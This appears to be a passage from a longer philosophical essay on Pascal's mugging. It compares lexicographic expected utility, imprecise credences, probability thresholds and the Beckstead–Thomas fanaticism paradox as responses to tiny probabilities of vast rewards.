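If r is 0, then r(V − 1) is 0, which is less than 1, so Pascal keeps his wallet for every finite V the mugger promises. An infinite V would give 0 · ∞, which is undefined. A general theory also has to cover options that differ only in infinitely unlikely outcomes, and Blume and colleagues supply a theory that does. Their agent has an ordered list of probability distributions and a single utility function, and she compares two options as follows.

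1. She calculates the expected utility of each option using the first distribution. If one is higher, she chooses it and stops.
2. If they tie, she calculates both again using the second distribution.
3. She continues down the list until one option comes out ahead. If none does, she is indifferent.

Economists call this lexicographic expected utility. Applied to the mugging, it gives the following figures:

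| | First distribution: mugger certainly dishonest | Second distribution: mugger certainly honest |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1 | V − 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Refusing wins in the first column. V appears only in the second, which Pascal never consults.

Blume and colleagues illustrate the theory with bets on their die. One bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is even slightly more than 1. If v is exactly 1, she prefers the second because it also pays if the die lands on an edge, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

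This behaviour violates the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. In the version that Blume and colleagues use, if x is better than y and y is better than z, then a gamble between x and z must be worse than y when the chance of x is positive but small enough, and better than y when that chance is large enough. Let x be one extra happy day for certain, let y be a free ticket that pays V days if the mugger is honest, and let z be nothing. A Pascal with r = 0 prefers the day to the ticket and the ticket to nothing. But he also prefers any positive chance of the day, however small, to the ticket, because that chance has positive expected utility in the first distribution and the ticket has zero.

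Blume and colleagues keep the axiom only for options that differ in a single outcome. Given that the mugger is honest, for example, Pascal still prefers a high enough chance of 3,000 days to 2,000 days for certain. The other axioms are the usual ones, including a complete and transitive ranking of options and independence. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions does not change which is better. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she were comparing lists of expected utilities as described above.

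The agent's choices completely determine the first distribution but not the later ones. Pascal's second distribution could give the mugger's honesty a probability of 1, 0.1 or one in a million without changing what Pascal does. He uses it only when two options pay the same if the mugger is dishonest, and any positive probability then favours the option that pays more if the mugger is honest. His behaviour therefore can't show how credible he finds the mugger, except that he finds honesty infinitely less likely than dishonesty.

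### Defining "infinitely more likely" by preferences

Blume and colleagues define "infinitely more likely" in terms of an agent's preferences, without mentioning probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two events, S and T, will happen. S is infinitely more likely than T if, whenever she prefers one option to another given S, she also prefers it overall, whatever the two options yield if T happens. Pascal prefers to keep his wallet given that the mugger is dishonest. If dishonesty is infinitely more likely than honesty, no reward for paying an honest mugger can reverse that preference.

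This definition agrees with a relative probability of 0 for single outcomes, but it can be stricter for events that combine several outcomes. Suppose a is infinitely more likely than b, and b is infinitely more likely than c. Then the probability of {b} relative to {a, c} is 0. But {a, c} is not infinitely more likely than {b} by the definition, because if two options have the same payoff in a and slightly different payoffs in c, a large payoff in b can reverse the agent's preference between them.

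When the distributions overlap, two outcomes can each be infinitely more likely than a third while their union is not. Take the coin that favours heads only in its second distribution, which is split evenly between heads and the edge. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but "heads or tails" is not. An option that pays 2 on heads beats one that pays 1 on heads and 1 on tails, because their expected payoffs are equal in the first distribution and the first option's is higher in the second. But if the losing option also pays 2 on the edge, it wins. Blume and colleagues remove this anomaly with a stronger continuity axiom, under which no outcome has positive probability in more than one distribution.

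### Events that no prize makes worth a bet

*Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi 2026) gives a similar definition. Suppose an agent prefers y to z. An event N is implausible for her if she still prefers y to any bet that gives her a prize x if N happens and z otherwise, however good x is. In the mugging, let y be the wallet, z an empty pocket and N the event that the mugger is honest. An agent who finds N implausible will keep her wallet whatever prize the mugger promises. In Siniscalchi's theory, an event is implausible for an agent exactly when she gives it probability 0.

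Events that an agent is virtually certain will not happen can still affect her choices. In Siniscalchi's example, a car manufacturer in the early 2000s is virtually certain that neither battery-powered nor fuel-cell cars are viable, and the government offers a research subsidy. If the subsidy covers only part of the cost, the firm does no research, however profitable a viable car would be. If it covers the full cost, the firm strictly prefers researching either technology to doing nothing.

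Siniscalchi represents such an agent by all the sequences of ordinary probability distributions that approach her conditional beliefs while giving a positive probability to every event she might learn. She prefers one option to another if the first eventually has the higher expected utility along every such sequence. This leaves some pairs of options unranked. If the firm's beliefs leave open which technology is more likely to be viable, it cannot rank a bet on battery cars against a bet on fuel cells, even if the first pays a billion dollars and the second pays one dollar. It can rank them if its beliefs fix the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the firm thinks that fuel cells can work only if batteries do, and that if batteries work, fuel cells have an even chance. Then battery cars are twice as likely to be viable as fuel-cell cars, and with equal profits the firm researches batteries.

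### When the likelier outcomes tie

The manufacturer's behaviour under a full subsidy seems sensible, and so does turning down a bet described in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017). The bettor pays a friend $1,000 if a die lands on its edge, and nothing happens otherwise. If landing on an edge has probability 0, ordinary expected utility theory assigns the same value to taking the bet and declining it, as in the betting argument for regularity, but lexicographic agents decline it. Blume and colleagues prove more generally that if every outcome has positive probability in some distribution on the list, the agent never chooses an option that is worse in some outcome and better in none.

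But the feature that makes her decline the bet also lets the mugger succeed with a different offer. Suppose he offers Pascal an identical wallet in exchange for his own and promises him V days of happiness. The exchange makes no difference if the mugger is lying, so the first distribution gives a tie, and Pascal accepts because of the promise. If the mugger charges any price for the exchange, even a hundredth of a livre, Pascal refuses, however large V is.

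Payoffs can still be weighted by relative probability when all the outcomes are infinitely unlikely. Suppose Pascal is indifferent between two streets home until a stranger on the left promises him 10^18 days for walking that way and a stranger on the right promises 10^6 days. Both are infinitely unlikely to deliver, but the stranger on the right is a billion times as likely to as the one on the left. Measured relative to the probability that the right-hand stranger is honest, the left street is worth 10^−9 × 10^18 = 10^9 days and the right street 10^6, so Pascal goes left. The right-hand stranger can win him back by promising more than 10^9 days. This matters more for a donor who must give a fixed sum to one of two funds, each of which can help only in infinitely unlikely circumstances, because the donor would choose between them just as a fanatic does.

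Pascal never gives up any expected utility in his first distribution, however often he breaks ties this way, so a series of such offers cannot take all his money. It could if he instead had a credence of 10^−16.

Siniscalchi's theory limits the tie-breaking further. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and landing on its edge is implausible. One option wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails, and the other, the edge bet, pays $1 if the coin lands on its edge. A lexicographic agent values both at 0 under her first distribution and takes the edge bet because the coin might land on its edge. Siniscalchi's agent does not rank them, since a tiny bias towards heads might be worth as much as the chance of the edge. For her, an implausible event breaks a tie when two options pay the same in every plausible outcome, as with the identical wallets, but not when the tie depends on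 probabilities being exactly equal.

Losses are more troubling than ties. If no finite reward can justify paying one livre, then by the same calculation no finite penalty can deter Pascal from accepting one. If he were offered a livre to risk V days of torture, to be inflicted only if the mugger is honest, he would take it, because the first distribution contains only the livre. Anyone who likes what r = 0 implies about the wallet must accept this implication too.

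### An undefined ratio

If r is *, then r(V − 1) is also *, which is neither greater nor less than 1. The calculation therefore gives Pascal no reason to pay or to refuse.

What he should do next depends on what * means. Sklar reads it as a wildcard that stands for every value and marks a loss of information. On another reading, the probability does not exist. Philosophers have used both ideas against Pascal's Wager.

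Hájek and Jackson discuss someone who might decline to assign any probability to God's existence, taking Pascal at his word that reason can decide nothing about it. The expected utility of wagering is then undefined, because there is no probability by which to multiply the value of salvation. An undefined quantity is not greater than a defined one, so the rule of maximizing expected utility does not require this person to wager. The mugger's victim can give the same reply, but it also removes the argument for refusing, since the expected utility of refusing, 0, is not greater than an undefined quantity either.

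The reading on which * stands for many values leads to imprecise credences, which philosophers represent by an interval or a set of probability functions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives an example of the evidence that motivates them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should one be that the next object will be toothpaste? It seems wrong to say 54%, or any other exact figure, and natural to say something like "between 10% and 80%". (Elga thinks the natural answer is mistaken.)

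Hájek (2000), in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, applied this to belief in God. Pascal's conclusion is supposed to hold for every probability function except those that assign probability 0 to God's existence. These functions can represent different people's opinions, or different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. If one of the precise versions of her opinion assigns 0, the argument fails on that version, so it does not establish that she must wager.

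For a finite reward V, the argument also fails at any positive probability below 1/V. If the reward is 10^18 days, paying is better at some probabilities between 10^−30 and 10^−10 and not at others. But the mugger names V last, and once he promises more than 10^30 days, paying is better at every probability in that interval. Only an interval that extends down to 0 contains, for every finite promise, probabilities too low to favour paying.

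Sklar's * allows every value from 0 to ∞, so it describes Pascal's view poorly. If he had no view about how honesty compares with dishonesty, he also couldn't decide whether to accept an offer of V days, for the price of a wallet, if the mugger is *dishonest*. Almost anyone would accept. Pascal is confident that the mugger is lying and unsure only how confident to be, so his credence in honesty is better represented by an interval from 0 to some small number b. Sklar's functions can't represent this interval, because they assign each comparison either one exact value or *.

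### Rules for imprecise credences

An option now has a range of expected utilities instead of one, and there are several ways to choose between ranges. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares them using a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%, and six bets on it:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected gain if heads is 28% likely | Expected gain if heads is 70% likely |
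|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

- The worst-case rule selects the bet whose lowest expected gain is highest, which is bet 5. The best-case rule selects the one with the highest expected gain anywhere in the range, which is bet 2.
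- Maximality rejects a bet only if some other bet is better on every admissible probability. Bet 5 always beats bet 4, and bet 1 always beats bet 6, so bets 1, 2, 3 and 5 are permissible.
- E-admissibility keeps only bets that are best on at least one admissible probability. Bet 2 is best if heads is less than 40% likely, bet 3 between 40% and two thirds, and bet 1 above that. Bet 5 is never best, so it goes.
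- Interval dominance rejects a bet only if its highest expected gain is below another bet's lowest. It rejects bet 4 alone.

The last three rules narrow the agent's choice as her beliefs become more definite. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even if she knows nothing, in which case it ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. Troffaes does not say which rule is best, though he suggests that interval dominance leaves too many options open.

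In *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Neiva applies all five rules to the Wager. If an agent's probability interval for God's existence excludes 0 and 1, she must wager under every rule. If the interval starts at 0, she must still wager under the best-case rule. Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, and here both allow her to wager. They also allow her to refuse if a secular life is at least as good as a religious one when there is no God.

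The rules transfer easily to the mugging. With a credence anywhere from 0 to b, paying has an expected gain between −1 and bV − 1, and refusing has a gain of 0. If bV is less than 1, Pascal should refuse under every rule. For larger promises the rules disagree. They also disagree in a different way about threats, as in Yudkowsky's original version, where the stranger will do enormous harm unless his victim pays. Call the harm L. Paying then costs 1 for certain, and refusing has an expected loss between 0 and bL. When bV and bL are both greater than 1, the verdicts are:

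| Rule | Promise of V | Threat of L |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Refuse | Pay |
| Best case | Pay | Refuse |
| Maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance | Either | Either |

In Pascal's mugging, the worst-case rule requires Pascal to refuse a mugger who promises a reward, but to hand over his wallet to one who makes a large enough threat. The permissive rules allow him to refuse or pay in either case.

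A further question is whether a reasonable interval can include 0. Duncan, in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, calls agnosticism about God with such an interval a form of dogmatism, and Neiva agrees that it is irrational. Updating gives some support to the charge of dogmatism, because the alley full of gold would raise the upper limit of Pascal's interval but leave the lower limit at 0. Hájek and Jackson note that a defender of regularity could make the lower limit infinitesimal, which brings back the problem of choosing an infinitesimal.

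Duncan also proposes treating the vague opinion itself as something to be uncertain about. If Pascal gives even a one-in-a-thousand weight to b, the top of his interval, his average credence is at least b/1,000. This is an ordinary positive credence, so a large enough promise will still persuade him.

### If every option has an undefined part

Pascal might leave other probabilities undefined besides that of the mugger's honesty. Any passer-by could be a magician who rewards generosity, and any action might set off a chain of events with enormous effects. If each of these prospects contributes an undefined term, then every option has an undefined expected utility and none is better than any other, so eating lunch is no better than being punched in the face.

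Some comparisons come out undefined only because of the order of calculation. Suppose Pascal can have soup, worth 3, or bread, worth 2, and a stranger might give him V days whichever he eats, with undefined probability. If he calculates the value of each meal separately, both are undefined, because under Sklar's provisional rule * plus any number is *. If he first subtracts the value of bread from the value of soup within each outcome, soup is better by 1 whether or not the stranger gives him anything, so he doesn't need the undefined probability. Hájek and Jackson mention decision theories that compare options by such differences. Maximality, as Troffaes defines it, also does this.

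The subtraction helps only if the strange prospect is the same for both options. Suppose choosing soup might change the chance of the reward by an amount that Pascal knows only to be between −d and d. The advantage of soup then lies between 1 − dV and 1 + dV. If V is 10^18, he cannot rank the meals once d exceeds 10^−18, and it is hard to see how he could rule out an influence that small. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, raises a realistic version of this worry. The indirect effects of charitable giving are overwhelmingly important and impossible to foresee, and he argues that under the maximality rule this undermines many of effective altruists' proposed rankings of causes. A contributor to the forum discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* expects nearly all options to become incomparable, and therefore permissible.

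Defenders of imprecise credences can accept much of this. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a forum essay defending such credences, suggests that when maximality permits several options, an agent may choose among them on grounds other than total utility. Pascal might eat the soup because he likes soup, and keep his wallet because he dislikes being robbed. He then behaves normally, but expected utility no longer supports his choices. He also has no grounds for objecting if a friend hands over her own wallet because she finds the mugger charming.

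Combining * with 0 gives a better reply. Suppose Pascal considers all the lavish rewards infinitely less likely than ordinary outcomes, and leaves only their probabilities relative to one another undefined. Soup is then better on the ordinary outcomes, which are compared first, and the undefined comparisons matter only when the options tie on those outcomes. Siniscalchi's car manufacturer similarly cannot rank the two technologies against each other, but knows not to spend money on either. A * between an extravagant outcome and an everyday one causes widespread problems, while a * between two extravagant outcomes causes few, provided that both have probability 0 relative to everyday outcomes.

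### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's objection is that imprecise credences can lead an agent to refuse free money. He considers two bets on some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Gain $5 | Gain $5 |

The agent knows she will be offered A and then, immediately afterwards, B. She cares only about money, and her opinion about H will not change between the two offers. Elga argues that rejecting both bets would be irrational, because accepting both guarantees her a $5 gain.

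If her credence in H is precise, she never turns down both bets. Bet A has a positive expected gain if her credence is below 60%, and bet B has one if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But if her credence is the interval from 10% to 80%, the expected gain from A ranges from $12.50 to −$5, and from B it ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality, each bet is then optional when she considers it alone, so she may turn down first one and then the other.

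Pascal can get into the same position. If his credence in the mugger's honesty runs from 0 to 10^−16 and V is 10^18, paying the mugger is worth between −1 and 99 days. Now suppose someone else offers him 1.1 days in return for giving up V days if the mugger keeps his word. That offer is worth between −98.9 and 1.1 days. If he accepts both offers, he gains exactly 0.1 days whatever the mugger does, yet he may refuse both. With r = 0 he would not refuse both, because he would take the 1.1 days.

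Elga rejects several ways to avoid the result. One is for the agent to bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her interval, here 45%. She must then put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, but evidence too vague to support an exact credence is surely too vague to support an exact price. Another is for her to narrow her interval whenever she acts, so that rejecting A commits her to a credence of at least 60%. But then someone who puts on a raincoat must become more confident of rain, though she has learned nothing about the weather.

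A more natural idea is that someone who rejects A should also form a plan to accept B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and might be offered B either after rejecting A or on its own. Her beliefs about the rain are the same in both cases, and so is every consequence of accepting or refusing B. He argues that rationality therefore cannot require her to accept B in one case and leave her free to refuse it in the other. He adds that if she doesn't mind breaking plans or mirrors, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of actions, and concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences.

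The argument is less secure against an agent who looks ahead. Elga includes the worst-case rule among those that allow her to reject both bets, and an agent who follows it does reject both if she considers each on its own, since their lowest expected gains are −$5 and −$7.50. But suppose she works out what she will do about B before deciding about A. If she has accepted A, adding B raises her worst case from −$5 to a certain gain of $5, so she will accept B too. If she has rejected A, she will reject B and end up with nothing. She foresees this, so she accepts A and gets $5. Under maximality, looking ahead does not determine her choice, because B remains optional whatever she did about A. This fits Chandler's view in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that some but not all varieties of the imprecise model satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga has not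 justified the stronger one.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if an imprecise credence is vague in the way that "tall" is. On one way of developing this view, a requirement holds if it holds however the agent's credence is made precise. Every precise credence requires her to accept at least one of Elga's bets, so she must accept at least one, although it is indeterminate which. It would be indeterminate whether Pascal ought to pay, since some precise versions of his credence favour paying and others do not.

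Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* follows the philosopher Sarah Moss in denying that imprecise agents need a special decision rule. When such an agent has to act, she identifies with one of the precise credences in her range and acts on it. If she identified with the same credence throughout, she would not reject both of Elga's bets. This approach helps Pascal only if he identifies with 0 or with a credence smaller than 1/V.

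## The line between very unlikely and infinitely unlikely

A relative probability of 0 lets Pascal refuse every finite promise, but he needs a reason to adopt it. The mugger could be honest, and Pascal himself put the chance of that at one in 10 quadrillion. Going from that to 0 is a bigger change than any reduction from one positive credence to another, though it may look like rounding off.

### A chain of halves

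If each outcome in a row is half as likely as the one before, the composition axiom makes the third 1/4 as likely as the first. Sklar notes that composition extends to paths of any length. If the ratios along a path have a definite product, the ratio between its ends must equal that product. The outcome n steps along is therefore 1/2^n as likely as the first. Sklar calls this pattern a finite geometric function. Since 1/2^n is positive for every n, no finite number of halvings reaches 0, and neither does any finite number of steps of one-thousandth or one-trillionth. Sklar allows a limiting version of the pattern that does reach 0, but only because each outcome in it is already 0 times as likely as the one before.

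If the last outcome in a finite sequence is infinitely less likely than the first, and every pair of outcomes is comparable, at least one outcome must be infinitely less likely than the one just before it.

Runs of heads form such a chain, because each further head halves the probability. Sklar doesn't apply his axiom to Pascal's mugging, but it can be applied as follows. Suppose the mugger's honesty has probability 0 relative to his dishonesty. Dishonesty is then 2^n times as likely as n heads in a row, so honesty has probability 0 · 2^n = 0 relative to n heads. Pascal's original credence of 10^−16 made honesty about as likely as 53 heads. With a ratio of 0, he must think it infinitely less likely than 53 heads, and even than a coin landing heads every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 tosses.

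Experience could hardly justify a ratio of 0. Suppose Pascal has watched a million muggers break their word, and each broken promise made honesty ten times less credible. His ratio would be 10^−1,000,000, which is still positive. Evidence with a positive probability on both hypotheses multiplies the ratio by a positive number. The 0 must therefore be there from the start, or come from evidence that was impossible or infinitely unlikely if the mugger was honest.

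Pascal could try to justify a probability of 0 by finding a part of the mugger's claim that has probability 0. The mugger will deliver only if magic exists, he commands it, and he uses it as he says. The probability of all three is the product of the probability of each given the ones before, so it is 0 only if one of these factors is 0. The last factor is unlikely to be 0, since magicians may be as honest as anyone else. The second isn't 0 either, because if somebody on Earth commands magic, the mugger is one of a finite number of candidates. The remaining factor is the probability that magic exists. Pascal has excellent grounds for thinking that the laws of nature exclude it, but those grounds also consist of finitely many observations, and physicists have revised laws before.

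A probability of 0 is easier to defend for the infinitely fine dart, because each point it could hit is one of infinitely many equally likely points. A similar argument would not help Pascal. If the mugger has powers, they might run out after one day, two days, three days and so on, and if all these limits are equally likely, each is infinitely unlikely. But any limit of at least 10^18 days would let the mugger keep the promise, and only finitely many limits are lower than that. By this reasoning, a mugger with magical powers could almost certainly keep it.

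### Promises of growing size

Pascal might say that only extravagant promises have a relative probability of 0 of being kept. The mugger could feel remorse and buy him a good dinner, so the event "the mugger provides at least one extra happy day" has a positive probability. Suppose that "at least 10^18 extra days" has probability 0 relative to it. We can get from one event to the other in a finite number of one-day steps. If Pascal can compare all these events, there must be some N for which "at least N + 1 days" is infinitely less likely than "at least N days". If he had already received N days, he would be certain that no more were coming. It is hard to think of anything he could know that would single out that day.

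He could avoid this by leaving some comparisons undefined, because a path with an undefined step doesn't constrain the ratio between its ends. But then he would have no view about some of the promises in between.

A better reply is that the drop comes where the means change. Ordinary kindness can provide a few happy days, but a million years would take magic. But ordinary means don't run out at a definite point. Suppose a woman of 110 has an even chance of surviving each further year. Her probability of reaching 1,000 is then 2^−890, or about 10^−268. That is positive, but far too small to tempt anyone, because the probability shrinks much faster than the number of years grows. Pascal can resist such a promise without assigning it probability 0. He needs a 0 only for magic, and he would have to justify it by the nature of magic rather than the size of the promise.

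### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Pascal might instead keep his credence of 10^−16 but ignore it when making decisions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this idea to a 1714 letter in which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. Hájek and Jackson quote a weaker principle, which Nicholas Smith proposed in 2014. Under it, for any lottery an agent faces, there is some positive probability below which she *need not* consider the outcomes.

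In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2024) describes an agent who deletes every outcome less probable than a threshold, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. If the threshold is one in a trillion, Pascal deletes the possibility that the mugger is honest, so paying has an expected value of −1 however much the mugger promises.

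A threshold allows for new evidence better than a relative probability of 0 does. If Pascal saw an alley full of gold, his credence would rise above the threshold and he would start to take the promise seriously, whereas a ratio of 0 would stay at 0. But a threshold also separates chances that differ only in degree. With a threshold of one in a trillion, Pascal would consider a prize for 39 heads in a row but ignore any prize for 40, however large. A relative probability of 0 doesn't create this cutoff, because no finite run of heads has probability 0 relative to another.

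### Dividing outcomes more finely

With a threshold, the decision can depend on how the agent describes the outcomes. Martin Smith imagines a householder who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and both kinds are equally harmful. The householder ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 15,000. If he lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists "asbestos dust" as a single outcome, its probability is one in 10,000 and he has to consider it. Listing outcomes as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem, because he could distinguish millions of mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete dust, each below the threshold, and ignoring them all would leave him nothing to calculate with.

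A relative probability of 0 avoids this problem in finite spaces, because zeros add up to zero. If blue and brown asbestos dust each have probability 0 relative to harmless dust, so does the outcome that the dust is one or the other. In Sklar's method for combining functions, an agent who subdivides her outcomes puts one function over the broad outcomes and another inside each of them. To compare parts of different outcomes, she multiplies the ratio of the first part to its whole, the ratio of the first whole to the second, and the ratio of the second whole to its part.

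Suppose Pascal divides both "wet evening" and "dry evening" into "honest mugger" and "dishonest mugger", with honesty infinitely less likely in each case. "Wet and honest" has probability 0 relative to "dry and dishonest", as it should. But comparing "wet and honest" with "dry and honest" requires multiplying 0 by ∞, which gives *. Subdividing therefore preserves the 0s but can leave the infinitely unlikely parts incomparable. The asbestos problem returns only in infinite spaces, where someone who ignored every point of probability 0 would ignore every place the dart could land.

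Chad Lee-Stronach's version of the threshold is closer to relative probability. An outcome is negligible if it is less than some fixed fraction, say a millionth, as likely as another outcome on the list. The agent can never delete every outcome, because the most likely one always remains. But Martin Smith points out that she may delete nothing if she divides the likely outcomes so finely that none is a million times as likely as any other. Dividing a likely outcome into a million equal parts multiplies an unlikely outcome's ratio to it by a million, but a ratio of 0 stays 0.

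He also objects that thresholds make some lotteries too easy to accept. Suppose somebody will kill an innocent person if a marked ticket is drawn from a barrel. With enough blank tickets, the probability of the death falls below any threshold, but nobody should ignore it. Ignoring only outcomes with a relative probability of 0 avoids this objection too, because every ticket in a finite lottery has a positive chance of being drawn.

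Beckstead and Thomas repair the threshold by grouping outcomes by value. Under what they call tail discounting, an outcome belongs to the bad tail if the probability of getting it or something worse is below the threshold, and to the good tail if the probability of getting it or something better is below the threshold. Outcomes in the tails are used only to break ties. Asbestos dust then counts, in full or in part, however the householder describes it, because the chance of something that bad is one in 10,000.

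But tail discounting still treats nearly equal probabilities very differently. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. With relative probability, outcomes in a higher class also take priority over those in a lower one, but probabilities on the two sides of the line never have a ratio close to 1. If one is positive and the other is 0, the first is infinitely many times the second.

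### Repeated risks and money pumps

Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that nobody can rationally neglect probabilities. According to Kaczmarek's summary of the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, people who do so pass up long shots worth taking and accept enormous risks for trivial rewards. For example, an agent who ignores probabilities below one in a million would accept a one-in-two-million risk of death for a penny. If she considered each offer separately, she could accept two million of them, which would give her about a 63% chance of dying for at most $20,000.

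Risks with a relative probability of 0 don't add up like this, because any finite number of them still total 0. But the objection to a single gamble remains. Pascal's willingness to risk torture for a livre is reasonable if he is right that the ratio is 0, but terrible if it is merely very small.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that someone who ignores a state altogether may choose an option that is worse in that state and better in none. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that the agent can break such ties by ordinary expected utility. The lexicographic rule also breaks them. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that breaking ties doesn't help when one option *almost* dominates another. If the first option is vastly better in the neglected state but a penny worse in every other state, the two aren't tied, and the agent rejects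 the first. This problem affects both thresholds and relative probabilities of 0.

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent prefers to make, that leaves her with a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who trades A for C, then C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back because she prefers it to B. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, argues that people who discount small probabilities can also be exploited, partly because they violate independence, the axiom about mixing two options with the same third one.

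In a made-up example, an agent values money in proportion to its amount and ignores probabilities below one in a million. A ticket with a 1 in 100,000 chance of $100 million is worth $1,000 to her, so she prefers it to $100 in cash. She holds a voucher for that ticket, valid only if a wheel stops on red, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

1. Her chance of the $100 million is now 1 in 10 million, so she ignores it. She pays 50 cents to exchange the voucher for one that gives her $100 if the wheel stops on red, which is worth $1 to her.
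2. If the wheel stops on red, the chance that the ticket will win is back above her threshold. She pays another 50 cents to have the ticket instead of the $100.

If the wheel stops on red, she has the ticket but has spent $1. Otherwise she has nothing and has spent 50 cents. Had she kept her first voucher, she would have had the same result either way without paying any fees. In this simple case, she could avoid this loss by predicting her second trade and refusing the first. Kosonen considers several such policies, including sticking to a plan, but still regards the money pump based on independence as a difficult challenge.

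This money pump doesn't work against a lexicographic agent whose probabilities are merely small. A 1 in 100 chance of the wheel stopping on red cannot turn a positive ratio into 0, so she counts the ticket both before and after the spin. Her rule satisfies independence but violates continuity, and Kosonen discusses a money pump for that axiom too. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but claims less for continuity. Relative probability therefore does better against money pumps than a threshold does, provided the agent leaves no comparisons undefined, since undefined comparisons would violate completeness.

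### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas describe someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1% of its current value.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
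|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but anyone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features.

- It is reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical: a large enough finite prize makes even the longest shot better than a sure payoff.
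- It is timid: at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- It is not transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses a chain of gambles that starts with a sure thing. If a theory isn't timid, a larger payoff can always compensate for a slightly lower probability, so each gamble can be better than the one before it. Finitely many slight reductions lead from certainty to any positive probability, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

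The probabilities in such a chain can approach 0 but never reach it, so relative probability doesn't prevent recklessness here. Suppose Pascal assigns a ratio of 0 to the chance that the mugger is honest, values each extra year of life equally, and maximizes expected utility among ordinary chances. He keeps his wallet, but he makes all 50,000 trades with the devil because every ticket has a known, positive probability.

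Timidity also has odd consequences. Suppose a mechanism has a 10% chance of operating and will save 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000 lives when it operates, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change seems clearly worthwhile. After 1,000 of them, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody if it fails. A theory that is timid at these probabilities implies that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, so it must reject one of the modifications or give up transitivity.

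*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, a 2024 blog post prompted by the devil's offer, argues instead that when decision theory leads to paradoxes or bad results, people can do without it, as they have for most of history. Pascal could then skip the calculation, but he would still need to judge when the stakes had become too large for it.

### Principles for and against fanaticism

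Wilkinson's view that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it draws support from three principles, listed by Kosonen, that together imply fanaticism:

- Stochastic dominance: a gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.
- Negative reflection: if one gamble would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better before the agent knows the answer.
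- Background independence: adding the same fixed amount of value to both gambles, in some place the agent cannot affect, doesn't change which is better.

The argument compares a long shot with a sure good of lower expected value. Suppose the agent is also uncertain how much value the distant past contained. If this uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot plus the value of the past stochastically dominates the sure good plus the value of the past, so the long shot is better. By negative reflection, there must then be some possible amount of past value such that the long shot would be better if she learned that this was the actual amount. By background independence, removing that amount from both options doesn't change which is better, so the long shot is better on its own.

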